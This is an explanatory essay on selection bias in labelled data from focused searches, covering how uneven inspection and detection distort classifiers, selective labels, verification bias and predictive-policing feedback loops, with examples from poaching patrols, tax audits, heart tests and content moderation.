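# Selection bias from focused searching, and how many labelled failures a classifier needs

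## What a search record contains and what a classifier learns from it

Selection bias from focused searching arises when people search some places harder than others and someone later treats their finds as representative of the whole. For example, park rangers log the poachers' snares they find, but they walk some parts of a park often and other parts never. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) uses six years of such logs from two national parks in Uganda and a wildlife sanctuary in Cambodia, with each area divided into one-kilometre squares. It labels a square positive for a given three months if rangers observed signs of poaching there, and negative if they did not. A park manager wants a model trained on these labels to show where poachers set snares, but the labels only show where rangers found them.

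Researchers have documented the same problem in tax audits, medical testing, conservation and content moderation. It also affects classifiers (programs that sort cases into kinds) built to flag harmful posts or attempts to misuse an AI system, because the known examples come from wherever reviewers, users and testers happened to look.

### Terms

The population is every case on which someone will use the classifier, such as every square of the park, every tax return filed in a year, or every message sent to a chatbot. A failure, or positive, is a case of what the searcher is looking for. Prevalence is the true share of failures in the population, and it can be very small. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, 2020) deals with prevalences between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 among the items left on a large social network after automated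 removal.

Search effort is the amount of inspection that a part of the population received, measured in patrol kilometres, reviews, hours or audits. A focused search puts much more effort into the parts where searchers expect failures than into the rest.

A label marks a case as "failure" or "clean". Developers fit a classifier to one group of labelled cases, the training set, and keep back another, the test set, to measure how well it works. Class balance is the share of failures in either set, and is easy to mistake for prevalence. In the poaching data, the share of positive labels was 14.3% in Murchison Falls, 4.7% in Queen Elizabeth National Park and 0.36% in Srepok, the Cambodian sanctuary. Srepok's low share may not mean that poaching was rare there. Its 72 rangers patrolled by motorbike, which Xu and colleagues think makes its negative labels less reliable, even though Srepok had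 the most search effort of the three areas in kilometres per square. Differences in how well people searched therefore probably explain part of the gap between 14.3% and 0.36%, but the labels alone are not enough to tell how much.

### Three chances behind every recorded failure

Before a failure can enter the record, someone has to inspect the case, the case has to be a failure, and the inspector has to notice. Multiplying the chances gives an identity on which most of the subject rests:

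chance that the record lists a case as a failure = chance that someone inspected it × chance that an inspection detects a real failure × chance that the case is a failure

In symbols, with *x* for the features of a case (the facts that the classifier takes as input, such as the distance to a river or the words of a message):

P(recorded | *x*) = P(inspected | *x*) × P(detected | inspected, failure, *x*) × P(failure | *x*)

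Short names will do for the three terms: the inspection chance, the detection chance and the failure chance.

The identity assumes that inspectors never record a clean case as a failure. This is nearly true for snares, because finding one proves that someone was poaching. A patrol that finds nothing is only weak evidence that no one was. Statisticians call this one-sided label noise. The assumption is less safe when the label depends on judgement. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) reread 1,000 posts that the social network's moderation service had labelled and disagreed with about one label in six.

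The inspection chance depends on the policy of whoever runs the search, and sometimes it is known exactly. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of audit that the United States tax authority, the IRS, runs side by side. One is a random sample of roughly 15,000 returns a year, drawn with known probabilities within groups of taxpayers. The other targets returns with a high risk score. The IRS fits that risk score to the random audits. It leaves the risk-selected audits out of both that fit and its estimate of how much tax goes unpaid through misreporting by individuals, even though it has already paid for those audits.

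Most organisations have no random audits. In hospitals, the inspection chance is the probability that a doctor orders a test, and researchers often record untested patients as healthy. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, write the resulting label as the true label multiplied by 1 if the patient was tested and 0 if not. An untested patient therefore gets a 0, however ill they are. Labels that exist only where an earlier decision-maker chose to look are called selective labels.

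Someone who inspects a case can still miss the truth about it, so the detection chance can be well below one. *Experimental estimation of snare detectability for robust threat monitoring* (O'Kelly, Rowcliffe and colleagues, 2018) suggests how far below, using a field experiment in a Cambodian wildlife reserve. Teams hid 115 dummy snares, some single and some in lines, across 22 one-kilometre squares. Two other teams then searched each square separately. The teams sought out local assistants with experience of hunting with snares, and they could go wherever they thought a hunter would. An average search found 20% of the snares, and the two searches together found 30%.

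In that experiment, searchers found 26% of the snares in evergreen forest and 15% in mixed forest, the reverse of what the researchers had expected. Even if hunters set equally many snares in both and patrols searched both equally, the records a classifier learns from would make evergreen forest look about 1.7 times as dangerous. Eleven snares turned up in both searches, but only about five would have if all the snares within each type of forest had been equally easy to find. Some were probably much easier to find than others, or lay nearer to the trails that every team favoured. The experiment was small, but its results fit the expectation that searchers record conspicuous failures first.

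The user of a classifier wants to know the chance of failure, but can't get it from the record without knowing something about the chances of inspection and detection. Suppose a park has an accessible district and a remote one, each with 1,000 squares, and records every square without a find as clean. Poachers are active in 30% of the accessible squares and 60% of the remote ones. Rangers inspect 90% of the accessible squares and 15% of the remote ones, and they detect poaching in a fifth of the active squares they inspect. The record will list 54 accessible squares as failures (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054) and 18 remote ones (0.15 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.018). The accessible district will therefore have three times as many recorded failures as the remote one, even though poachers are active in half as many of its squares.

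Versions of the identity appear throughout the technical literature, often with two of the terms combined. In positive-unlabelled learning, which means training from known failures plus cases of unknown status, researchers combine inspection and detection into a single "propensity score", the chance that a real failure gets a label. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) show in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* that the chance of a label equals this score times the failure chance. That is enough for many calculations, but it is still useful to keep inspection and detection separate because they have different remedies. Sending rangers to new squares increases inspection but doesn't help them notice the snares they walk past.

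### Fitting a classifier to the record

A typical classifier computes a score between 0 and 1 for each case from its features, using a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Fitting the classifier means adjusting the parameters to make the scores match the labels in the training set as closely as possible. The most common measure of disagreement, log loss, adds a penalty of −log(*s*) for each labelled failure with score *s* and −log(1 − *s*) for each case labelled clean.

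If the 1,000 accessible squares all have the same features, they must all get the same score, *s*. The total penalty is −54 log(*s*) − 946 log(1 − *s*), which is smallest when *s* = 54/1,000, the share of squares with a recorded failure. Real training sets rarely hold many identical cases, so a classifier has to pool similar ones, but the target is the same. A classifier trained naively, with the labels taken at face value, therefore learns the product of the three chances instead of the failure chance. More records from the same patrols would bring its score closer to 0.054, still far below the true failure chance of 0.3.

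For text, developers often start from a pretrained language model, a network already trained to predict words in a very large body of writing. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples so that the network outputs a failure score. Because the network already encodes a great deal about language, fine-tuning can work with far fewer labelled examples than training from scratch. However, it does not change the target, because the fine-tuned model still fits the same labels and therefore learns the same product.

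Training only on the inspected cases removes the inspection chance from what the classifier learns. But even with perfect detection, the classifier then learns the failure chance among inspected cases, which equals the failure chance among everyone with the same features only if the inspectors had no clues beyond those features. (The identity needs the same condition; without it, its last term has to be the failure chance among inspected cases.) Doctors usually do have other clues. If a doctor sends a patient with an unremarkable electrocardiogram (ECG) for an invasive heart examination, the patient has probably shown some other alarming sign, so among examined patients an unremarkable ECG can be associated with disease.

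In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) fine-tuned three pretrained ECG models on patients who had undergone such an examination, to predict which of them would need a blocked artery reopened or bypassed. They then measured how often each model ranked a patient with a bad outcome above a patient without one, where guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.740 and 0.770 among examined patients, but between 0.381 and 0.478, worse than guessing, among patients who had had no test.

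The two figures are not strictly comparable. Nobody knows which of the untested patients had blocked arteries, so the researchers used major cardiac events within 30 days as a stand-in, and part of the drop may come from this change of outcome. But models trained only on the kinds of heart attack that show up clearly on an ECG scored between 0.680 and 0.709 on the same stand-in, so ECGs did carry information about it.

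### From scores to decisions

A classifier's scores become decisions when someone sets a threshold and flags every case at or above it. Suppose a classifier scores 10,000 messages, of which 100 are failures (a prevalence of 1%).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of failures that the classifier flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are failures, 80 out of 179, or about 45%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean cases that the classifier flags, 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Lowering the threshold raises recall or leaves it unchanged, but adds false positives. Precision also depends on prevalence, so it would fall if fewer of the messages were failures, even if recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same.

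Filling in such a table requires knowing the true status of every case, including those nobody flagged. Precision is easier to measure, since reviewers need only reread the flagged cases. Measuring recall requires checking cases outside the record. On Bluesky, Singh and colleagues found a precision of 0.837 from the 1,000 labelled posts mentioned above. They then read 1,000 random posts and judged 4.5 times as many to be harmful as the service had labelled, which gives a recall of 0.222.

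The recall estimate of 0.222 is rough. According to *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), the service issued 11.9 million labels between March and December 2025, while users wrote 1.14 billion posts. At about one label per hundred posts, a random sample of 1,000 posts would contain about ten labelled ones, and the estimate would rest on a few dozen posts that the researchers themselves judged harmful. Still, the estimate would have to be very wrong for the true recall to satisfy a moderator.

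### Two questions

How does uneven searching affect a model trained on its results, and how many known failures does a classifier need before it works? For the second question, a count of examples means little without some idea of how the search found them.

Suppose that failures come in ten equally common forms, and that a search has found a hundred examples of just two of them. Real collections can be skewed in a similar way. Kumagai and colleagues remark that public blocklists in computer security tend to contain the widely known types of malicious data. Thirty examples drawn at random from all failures would include three of each form on average, and the chance of missing any given form would be 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%. If a classifier has to learn each form separately, the thirty examples are more useful than the hundred. If the forms are so similar that learning two is enough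 to recognise the rest, the hundred may well be the better set. Which case applies has to be tested, and may differ from one kind of failure to another.

People focus their searches because random sampling takes many reviews when failures are rare. Finding thirty failures this way takes about 3,000 reviews at a prevalence of 1% and about 300,000 at a prevalence of one in 10,000.

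## Three ways focused searching distorts a trained model

Focusing a search reduces the number of reviews needed, but it can distort a model trained on the results in three ways. The distortions a developer faces depend on how the searchers chose cases and what the developer does with the uninspected ones.

One example illustrates all three distortions. Regions A and B each contain 5,000 cases, including 100 failures (2%). Inspectors visit 2,000 cases in A but only 200 in B. They detect 80% of the failures they inspect and never mistake a clean case for a failure. The classifier's only feature is the region. Since the two regions are equally risky, a good classifier should give them the same score.

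### Uneven coverage

Suppose the inspectors pick cases at random within each region. On average, they will inspect 40 failures in A and detect 32, and they will inspect 4 in B and detect 3.2. Detected failures make up 1.6% of the inspected cases in both regions (32 of 2,000 and 3.2 of 200), so a classifier trained on those cases correctly scores the two regions the same. Missed failures lower both scores below the true rate of 2% by the same factor.

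This works whenever failures and clean cases with the same features *x* have the same chance of inspection:

P(inspected | *x*, failure) = P(inspected | *x*, clean), which implies P(failure | *x*, inspected) = P(failure | *x*)

Statisticians call such labels "missing at random", even though the chance of inspection can differ between regions, here by a factor of ten. *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues, 2024) compares the situation to covariate shift, in which the training data and the population have different mixes of features but the same relation between features and labels.

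B's score is unreliable because it rests on about three finds. If the inspectors make exactly three, the usual 95% confidence interval for B's rate runs from 0.3% to 4.3%, compared with 1.1% to 2.3% for A with 32 finds. They have a 4% chance of finding nothing in B and about a 10% chance of finding six or more, which would make B look nearly twice as risky as A. More random inspections in B would reduce this uncertainty.

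Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, argues that selection on recorded features does no harm if the features include everything that predicts the label and the classifier's formula is flexible enough to express the true relation. Hand doubts that anyone could confidently claim both. To see why flexibility matters, suppose the record also notes whether a case involves cash, and cash is a sign of failure in A but not in B. A formula too simple to treat the regions separately will mostly fit A's pattern, because A supplies ten inspected cases for every one from B.

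### Clues missing from the record

Inspectors who can make only 200 visits in B would probably follow tips or go where something looked wrong, rather than choose at random. Suppose 10% of the cases they choose this way are real failures. They then inspect 20 failures and detect 16, which is 8% of inspected cases. B now looks five times as risky as A, although nothing about B has changed.

The size of the distortion follows from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to write in odds (the chance of failure divided by the chance of no failure). Let *a* be the chance that inspectors choose a failure with features *x*, and *b* the chance that they choose a clean case with the same features. Schubert and colleagues use the rule in this form:

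odds of failure among inspected cases = odds among all cases × *a*/*b*

odds of failure among uninspected cases = odds among all cases × (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)

In B, the inspectors chose 20 of the 100 failures (*a* = 0.2) and 180 of the 4,900 clean cases (*b* ≈ 0.037), so *a*/*b* is about 5.4. As a result, the failure rate is 10% among the inspected cases, compared with 2% overall and 1.7% among the 4,800 uninspected cases.

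More inspections of the same kind would not help, because B's score would converge on 8%. But if *a*/*b* were the same everywhere, the classifier would still rank cases correctly, since all the odds would grow by the same factor. The ranking goes wrong when inspectors follow suspicion more closely in some places than in others, as they do here, where *a*/*b* is 1 in A and 5.4 in B.

The software company C3 AI describes an extreme version in *Common Prototyping Problem*, part of its guide for developers. Its fraud model did badly on one remote island, where every past investigation had found fraud. Investigators had wanted to be sure of fraud before making the journey, so the model learned to give every customer on the island a high score. The company gives no figures.

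### Uninspected cases filed as clean

Go back to random inspection, but suppose that the developer trains on all 10,000 cases and labels the uninspected ones clean. A now has 32 recorded failures among 5,000 cases (0.64%), and B has 3.2 (0.064%). A looks ten times as risky as B. With equal detection in both regions,

recorded rate in A ÷ recorded rate in B = (inspection chance in A ÷ inspection chance in B) × (failure chance in A ÷ failure chance in B)

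The last ratio is 1, so the whole tenfold difference comes from the inspectors' schedule. Chang and Wiens call this "disparate censorship" when it affects groups of patients. They cite evidence that doctors under-test women for cardiovascular disease. A model trained on such records may recommend fewer tests for women than for men.

The two bad habits, following unrecorded suspicions and filing uninspected cases as clean, can also occur together:

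| How inspectors chose cases in B | Training data | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Inspected cases only | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| On suspicion | Inspected cases only | 1.6% | 8% |
| At random | All cases, uninspected ones labelled clean | 0.64% | 0.064% |
| On suspicion | All cases, uninspected ones labelled clean | 0.64% | 0.32% |

In the last row the distortions partly cancel. The same 200 suspicion-led inspections can make B look five times as risky as A or half as risky, depending on what the developer does with the other 4,800 cases. So someone who knows only that the search was uneven can't tell which region's risk the classifier will overestimate.

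### The selective labels problem

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail as its main example. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if a judge releases that defendant, and the judge may act on information that isn't in any file. Lenders have the same problem because they see repayments only from the applicants they accept. According to Hand, the problem is so common in consumer finance that the industry has its own name for it, "reject inference".

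Collecting more cases from the same decision-makers does not remove this bias. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that the error rate measured on labelled cases can differ from the true error rate however large the sample grows. To remove the bias, a developer would have to adjust for the clues the decision-makers used, which are missing from the data.

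If the decision-makers knew more than the record contains, a developer can often learn only a range of possible values. In region B, the suspicion-led inspections found 20 real failures. If nothing is known about the other 4,800 cases, B's true failure rate could be anywhere between 0.4% (20 of 5,000) and 96.4% (4,820 of 5,000). Economists call this partial identification. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains ranges of this general kind for the performance of decision rules. To get single figures, it assumes that labels are missing at random and that cases of every kind have a real chance of getting a label.

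De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that it is rarely reasonable to assume every kind of case has a real chance of being labelled, even when the record contains every clue. The people who decide which cases get a label are usually trying to predict that same label. If they find some kind of case easy to predict, they may always make the decision that leaves it unlabelled. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so court records may contain no cases that show whether murder defendants return to court after release.

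The standard correction weights each labelled case by one divided by its chance of being labelled. In region B under random inspection, each inspected case would count 25 times (1 ÷ 0.04). But if nobody ever inspects a kind of case, there are no labelled cases to weight, and any score the classifier gives that kind is an extrapolation from other kinds. Chang and Wiens make a similar point about medical tests. If doctors order a test only when symptoms pass some threshold, the training data has no test results for patients below it.

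De-Arteaga and colleagues looked for this problem in records of 83,311 referrals to the child maltreatment hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, between 2010 and 2014. Call workers decide which referrals to investigate. Only the investigated referrals had an available outcome, which was whether the authorities removed the child from home within two years. The researchers trained one model to predict the workers' decisions and another, using only the investigated cases, to predict removal. If the removal model gave high scores to calls that workers confidently dismissed, either the model or the workers had to be wrong.

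The real data showed little sign of this, but the test was weak because the first model confidently predicted dismissal for only a few calls. The researchers then altered the data so that workers dismissed every call with a predicted chance of investigation of 90% or less, and were always right to do so. This time the removal model did not generalise to the dismissed calls, and tests on the investigated calls alone did not reveal the failure.

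### How searching a group more can make it look safer

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows that a model trained on the records of biased people can be biased in the opposite direction from them when the searchers use unrecorded clues and the developer trains only on searched cases. Critics of predictive policing and automated hiring often say "bias in, bias out", meaning that the model will be biased in the same direction as the people whose records it was trained on.

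In their model, police officers decide which pedestrians to search for contraband. An officer knows the recorded facts about a person (*X*, such as age and location), some unrecorded ones (*U*, such as the person's behaviour) and the person's race (*R*, equal to 1 for African Americans and 0 for white people). Finding contraband is worth 1 to the officer, and each search costs *c*. A biased officer also gets an extra payoff, τ, from searching an African American. The officer therefore searches when

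P(contraband | *X*, *U*, *R*) ≥ *c* − τ*R*

The larger the bias τ, the less suspicion an officer needs before searching an African American.

To illustrate the result with made-up numbers, suppose the people in one group all look the same in the records. Judging by their behaviour, one in ten has a 30% chance of carrying contraband, three in ten have a 10% chance, and the other six have a 2% chance. The group's true average is 7.2%.

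| Officers search anyone whose chance is at least | Share of the group searched | Contraband rate among those searched | Finds as a share of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| 5% | 40% | 15% | 6% |
| 0% | 100% | 7.2% | 7.2% |

As the bar falls, officers search more people whose behaviour gave little reason for it, so a smaller share of searches succeed. A classifier trained on searched people therefore rates the group as less risky the more biased the officers are. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. They prove that, in their model, the predicted risk for the group never rises as τ increases, while the prediction for the other group stays the same. In the odds formula, heavier searching lowers *a*/*b* towards 1, from 5.5 in the top row of the table to 2.3 in the middle row.

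The classifier is still inaccurate despite the reversal. In the middle row, it overstates the group's risk by a factor of two. The officers' bias led them to collect a more representative sample of that group, so the overstatement is smaller than it would be if they had been more selective.

The usual result returns in the last column, where the developer labels unsearched people as clean and the group's score rises from 3% to 6% as the officers become more biased. The score also rises if the developer trains the model to predict whether an officer will search someone, because the share of the group searched rises from 10% to 40%. Rambachan and Roth prove both results too. They note that predicting the human decision is common in automated hiring, so the choice of label there can decide whether the model reproduces the managers' prejudice. If a biased manager demands more of applicants from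 one group, those who get hired will tend to be unusually good, so a model trained on their performance will favour the group, while one trained on the hiring decisions will score it lower.

Rambachan and Roth also tested the argument on records of New York City's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, covering more than 350,000 searches. They treated the officer's stated reason for each stop as the unrecorded clue. They took the stops in which officers did search and "undid" searches of the people with the lowest predicted chance of carrying contraband, using a separate cut-off for each race. They kept half of the searches each time, but varied the share of African Americans among them from 80% to 95%. As that share rose, a model trained on the remaining searches put fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while models that predicted the search, or that counted unsearched people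 as carrying no contraband, put more of them there.

This confirms that the effect also occurs in finite data with an ordinary statistical model. It is weaker evidence about real policing, because the researchers built the bias into the data in the form their theory assumes. The theory still holds under some departures from its assumptions, such as random errors in the officers' judgement. If the developer leaves race out of the model, and the other features don't reveal it, the effect can be in either direction.

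#### What if the labels are wrong?

Rambachan and Roth assume that searches reveal the truth without bias, but say that biased search results are often a serious concern in practice. Suppose officers in the table above use the 20% bar for one group and, out of bias, the 5% bar for an otherwise identical group. The contraband rate among people searched is 30% in the first group and 15% in the second. If officers also recorded finds in about 18% of the second group's clean searches, by planting evidence or misjudging what they saw, that group's rate would rise to 30% and the reversal would disappear.

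Missed failures can do the same. If officers found all the contraband in the second group but only half of it in the first, both groups would show 15%. Detection can plausibly differ by nearly that much, since searchers in the Cambodian snare experiment found snares about 1.7 times as often in one type of forest as in the other. But officers who search many people may hurry and miss more, which would strengthen the reversal. I would therefore trust the direction of the reversal only where there is some check on the labels.

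Label errors do less damage to the ranking when they are spread evenly. Hand considers the case where the same small share of failures and of clean cases is mislabelled. The scores keep their order, but the odds move towards even, which changes the scores considerably when failures are rare. If 2% of cases are failures and 1% of each kind are mislabelled, the recorded failure rate is almost 3%, and a third of the recorded failures are clean.

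A label can also accurately record something other than what the model is meant to predict. Arrest records, often used as a stand-in for offences, reflect where the police were as well as who broke the law. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses such problems to argue that giving a model more information can make it worse, contrary to a widely held view. In the example of regions A and B, when the developer files uninspected cases as clean, a classifier that has the region as an input rates A ten times as risky as B. A classifier without that input gives every case the same score, about 0.35%, and so correctly rates the two regions as equally risky.

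### When an ordinary heart trace predicts disease

In the heart study by Schubert and colleagues, models trained on patients who had undergone an invasive examination ranked untested patients worse than guessing would. The training data came from 2,437 emergency-department visits that led to the examination. Another 65,854 visits, 27 times as many, led to neither this examination nor a stress test.

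The researchers explain the failure by dividing heart disease into a form that shows up on an ECG and a form that doesn't. Doctors find the hidden form through symptoms or blood tests, so that form is especially common among patients who get the examination despite an ordinary ECG. The model never receives the symptoms or blood test results.

They simulated this with a single ECG reading between 0 (ordinary) and 1 (very abnormal). Hidden disease had no relation to the reading and made up 70% of all disease. When testing was fully targeted, their settings imply that doctors test 82% of the patients with hidden disease at a reading of 0, but only 14% of those without it, so *a*/*b* is about 6. At a reading of 1, doctors test 90% of both groups, and *a*/*b* is 1. Working the formulas through gives these shares of patients with disease:

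| | Ordinary ECG (reading 0) | Very abnormal ECG (reading 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Tested patients | 75% | 56% |
| Untested patients | 14% | 56% |

A classifier that learns the top row perfectly will put untested patients in the wrong order. In the simulation, it scored 0.38 on a ranking measure where guessing scores 0.5. Weighting the tested patients by their chance of being tested, estimated from the ECG reading alone, left the score at 0.38. Including the doctors' other clue in that estimate raised the score to 0.64.

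The reversal required both a lot of hidden disease and heavily targeted testing. With 70% of disease hidden, the score fell below 0.5 only once testing was about 60% of the way from random to fully targeted. With fully targeted testing, the score fell below 0.5 only once 35–40% of disease was hidden. Milder versions of these conditions would weaken a classifier without causing a reversal.

The researchers checked the explanation on real patients, using 19,955 ECGs from a hospital in Chongqing, China, where every patient had had their coronary arteries examined. They trained a separate model for each form of heart disease and applied it to the untested emergency patients. For the model trained on fully or almost fully blocked arteries, which tend to show on an ECG, the rate of major cardiac events within 30 days rose from 2.7% in the lowest tenth of scores to 30.5% in the highest. For the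 model trained on unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, the rate fell from 34.3% to 5.7%. A model trained on all the forms together scored 0.517, little better than guessing.

The angina result fits the theory, but part of it may have a simpler explanation. The model had to tell unstable angina from everything else in the Chongqing data, and about 15% of those ECGs came from patients with acute heart attacks, so signs of a heart attack would lower a patient's score even if doctors had tested everyone. The model also ranked examined emergency patients backwards on cardiac events, with a ranking score of 0.402, so moving to untested patients can't explain the whole reversal. This explanation applies less to the models trained at the emergency department, because their target (an artery reopened or bypassed) includes many heart attacks.

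### Verification bias

The same selection that distorts what a classifier learns can also distort the measurements people use to judge it. Medical researchers call this verification bias, because it arises when only some patients get the definitive test that would verify a diagnosis. Schubert and colleagues trace the idea to papers from 1978 and 1983.

The classifier in the earlier example scores 10,000 messages, 100 of them failures. It flags 80 failures and 99 clean messages, so its recall is 80% and its false-positive rate is 1%. If reviewers check all 179 flagged messages but only a random one in twenty of the other 9,821, they will find about one missed failure and 490 clean messages in the unflagged sample. Calculated from the checked messages alone, recall is 80 out of 81, or 99%, and the false-positive rate is 99 out of 589, or 17%. Both figures are far too high, so the classifier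 looks better at catching failures and much worse at leaving clean messages alone than it really is. The precision of 45% is correct because the reviewers checked every flagged message.

*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) measured such errors in simulations with a classifier whose true recall was 0.75. Recall appeared to be 0.63 when the labelled cases were mainly hard to classify, and 0.85 when they were mainly easy. In another simulation, every clean case had a label but only half of the failures did, regardless of their features. The recall estimate was still correct, at 0.75, but the classifier's scores no longer matched the observed share of failures.

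A benchmark built from available outcomes also measures error only for people whose outcomes were recorded, such as borrowers who got a loan (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025). The existing decision system therefore produces the data used to evaluate its replacement. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, treats this as the core of the selective labels problem.

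Acting on a classifier's predictions can also distort later measurements of its performance. Corbin and colleagues trained models on Stanford hospital data to identify blood tests with predictable results, so that doctors could skip them. They then simulated doctors following this advice. The skipped tests were the easiest to predict, and since they produced no results, only the harder cases were left for measuring performance. The models appeared to rank cases up to 20% worse than they really did, which might have led a hospital to withdraw a tool that was working as intended.

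## What happens when the model decides where to search next

Organisations often use a model's scores to plan the next search. They fit a model to the recorded failures, inspect where its scores are highest, add the new finds to the record, and fit the model again. This is a feedback loop, because the model's scores affect the data it is later trained on.

When a model's scores guide the next search, the resulting loop can increase, preserve or reduce the bias left by earlier searches. Which happens depends on how closely the search follows the scores and on how the developer treats the cases nobody inspected.

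### Three more years in regions A and B

In the earlier example, regions A and B were equally risky, and inspectors found an average of 32 failures in 2,000 random visits to A and 3.2 in 200 visits to B. Suppose that each region has 5,000 new cases a year, that the organisation can make 2,200 visits a year, and that the developer labels uninspected cases as clean. The table shows the average number of recorded failures in A and B under three ways of planning the visits.

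| How planners divide the visits | Start | After year 1 | After year 2 | After year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to recorded failures | 32 and 3.2 (10 to 1) | 64 and 6.4 (10 to 1) | 96 and 9.6 (10 to 1) | 128 and 12.8 (10 to 1) |
| All to the region with more recorded failures | 32 and 3.2 (10 to 1) | 67.2 and 3.2 (21 to 1) | 102.4 and 3.2 (32 to 1) | 137.6 and 3.2 (43 to 1) |
| Equally | 32 and 3.2 (10 to 1) | 49.6 and 20.8 (2.4 to 1) | 67.2 and 38.4 (1.8 to 1) | 84.8 and 56 (1.5 to 1) |

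In the first row, the error stays the same size, but the record behind it quadruples, so the false tenfold difference looks better established every year. In the second row, the error grows. Even an equal division takes years to dilute the old record.

Training only on inspected cases would avoid this problem on average, because both regions show failures in 1.6% of visits. But the inspectors would still have about a 17% chance of finding at most one failure in their first 200 visits to B, which would make its failure rate look like 0.5% or less. If planners always choose the region that looks riskier, they will not go back to B, and nobody will discover the mistake. If B had looked too risky instead, they would have gone there next and corrected the estimate. Following the scores therefore tends to correct overestimates but not underestimates.

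*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) raises a similar concern about insurers, who must choose which claims to investigate. If an insurer updates its model only with the claims it selected, learning can be inconsistent, meaning the model may never converge on the truth however many claims come in. The insurer has to balance exploitation (using what it already knows to catch fraud) with exploration (investigating other claims in case they reveal new types of fraud).

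### Drug crime in Oakland

The best-known empirical case is a simulation in Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016), based on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated where people actually used drugs by combining a synthetic population of the city with a national health survey. Estimated drug use was fairly even, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

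Lum and Isaac then applied an algorithm published by PredPol, a large vendor of predictive policing software. The algorithm raises the predicted crime rate in a grid square for a while after each crime recorded there. Over 2011, it would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal.

A single round of training on uneven records can produce that result without a loop. To study the loop, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes observed in every square the algorithm targeted, and fed the extra crimes into later predictions. The predicted gap between targeted and other squares widened. This shows how the algorithm responds to extra discoveries, but not how many extra discoveries real patrols make, because they chose the 20% themselves.

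The survey-based estimates placed drug use at people's homes, and critics objected that people don't always take drugs there. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that most drug use happens indoors, and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession rather than dealing. She also pointed out that the loop simulation works the same way even if the estimates of drug use are wrong.

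PredPol objected that it does not predict drug crime. According to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, the company avoids drug crime because police can enforce those laws selectively. This is a fair defence of the product, but it concedes that selective enforcement can bias the records. The Markup (2021) also notes that the Oakland study did not use any of PredPol's predictions.

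The main evidence on the other side is a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police, analysed in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018). Each day, either an algorithm or a police analyst was picked at random to draw the officers' map of twenty small target areas. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars. The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ detectably between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled on algorithm days, but those areas also had more crime, and arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the third.

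The trial is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more skewed than the analysts' maps did. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't establish that either was free of bias. It is also a weak test for a feedback loop, because the two kinds of map alternated from day to day, so any distortion that built up in the police records over months could have affected both. The Markup attributes the Los Angeles research to PredPol's founders, though they acknowledge that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests or discretionary crimes instead.

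### The urn model

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) reduced the loop to a model simple enough to solve. One officer covers two districts, north and south. An urn holds a red ball for every crime recorded in the north and a black ball for every crime recorded in the south. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. The chance of a discovery equals the district's true crime rate, λ_N in the north and λ_S in the south.

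If the two districts have equal rates, the officer never learns this, and the share of patrols going north settles at a random value. That value follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. With 60 red and 40 black, the north ends up with 50% to 69% of patrols in about 95 cases out of 100.

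If the rates differ, the district with more crime eventually gets all the patrols. With *n*_N red and *n*_S black balls in the urn, the chance that the next new ball is black is

*n*_S λ_S / (*n*_N λ_N + *n*_S λ_S)

Suppose the rates are 10% in the north and 11% in the south. When half the balls in the urn are black, 52.4% of new balls will be black. When the urn reaches 52.4% black, that figure rises to 54.8%. The black share is always higher among new balls than in the urn, so the urn's black share keeps climbing. Ensign and colleagues show that it tends to 100%, whereas dividing patrols in proportion to the rates would send 52.4% of them south.

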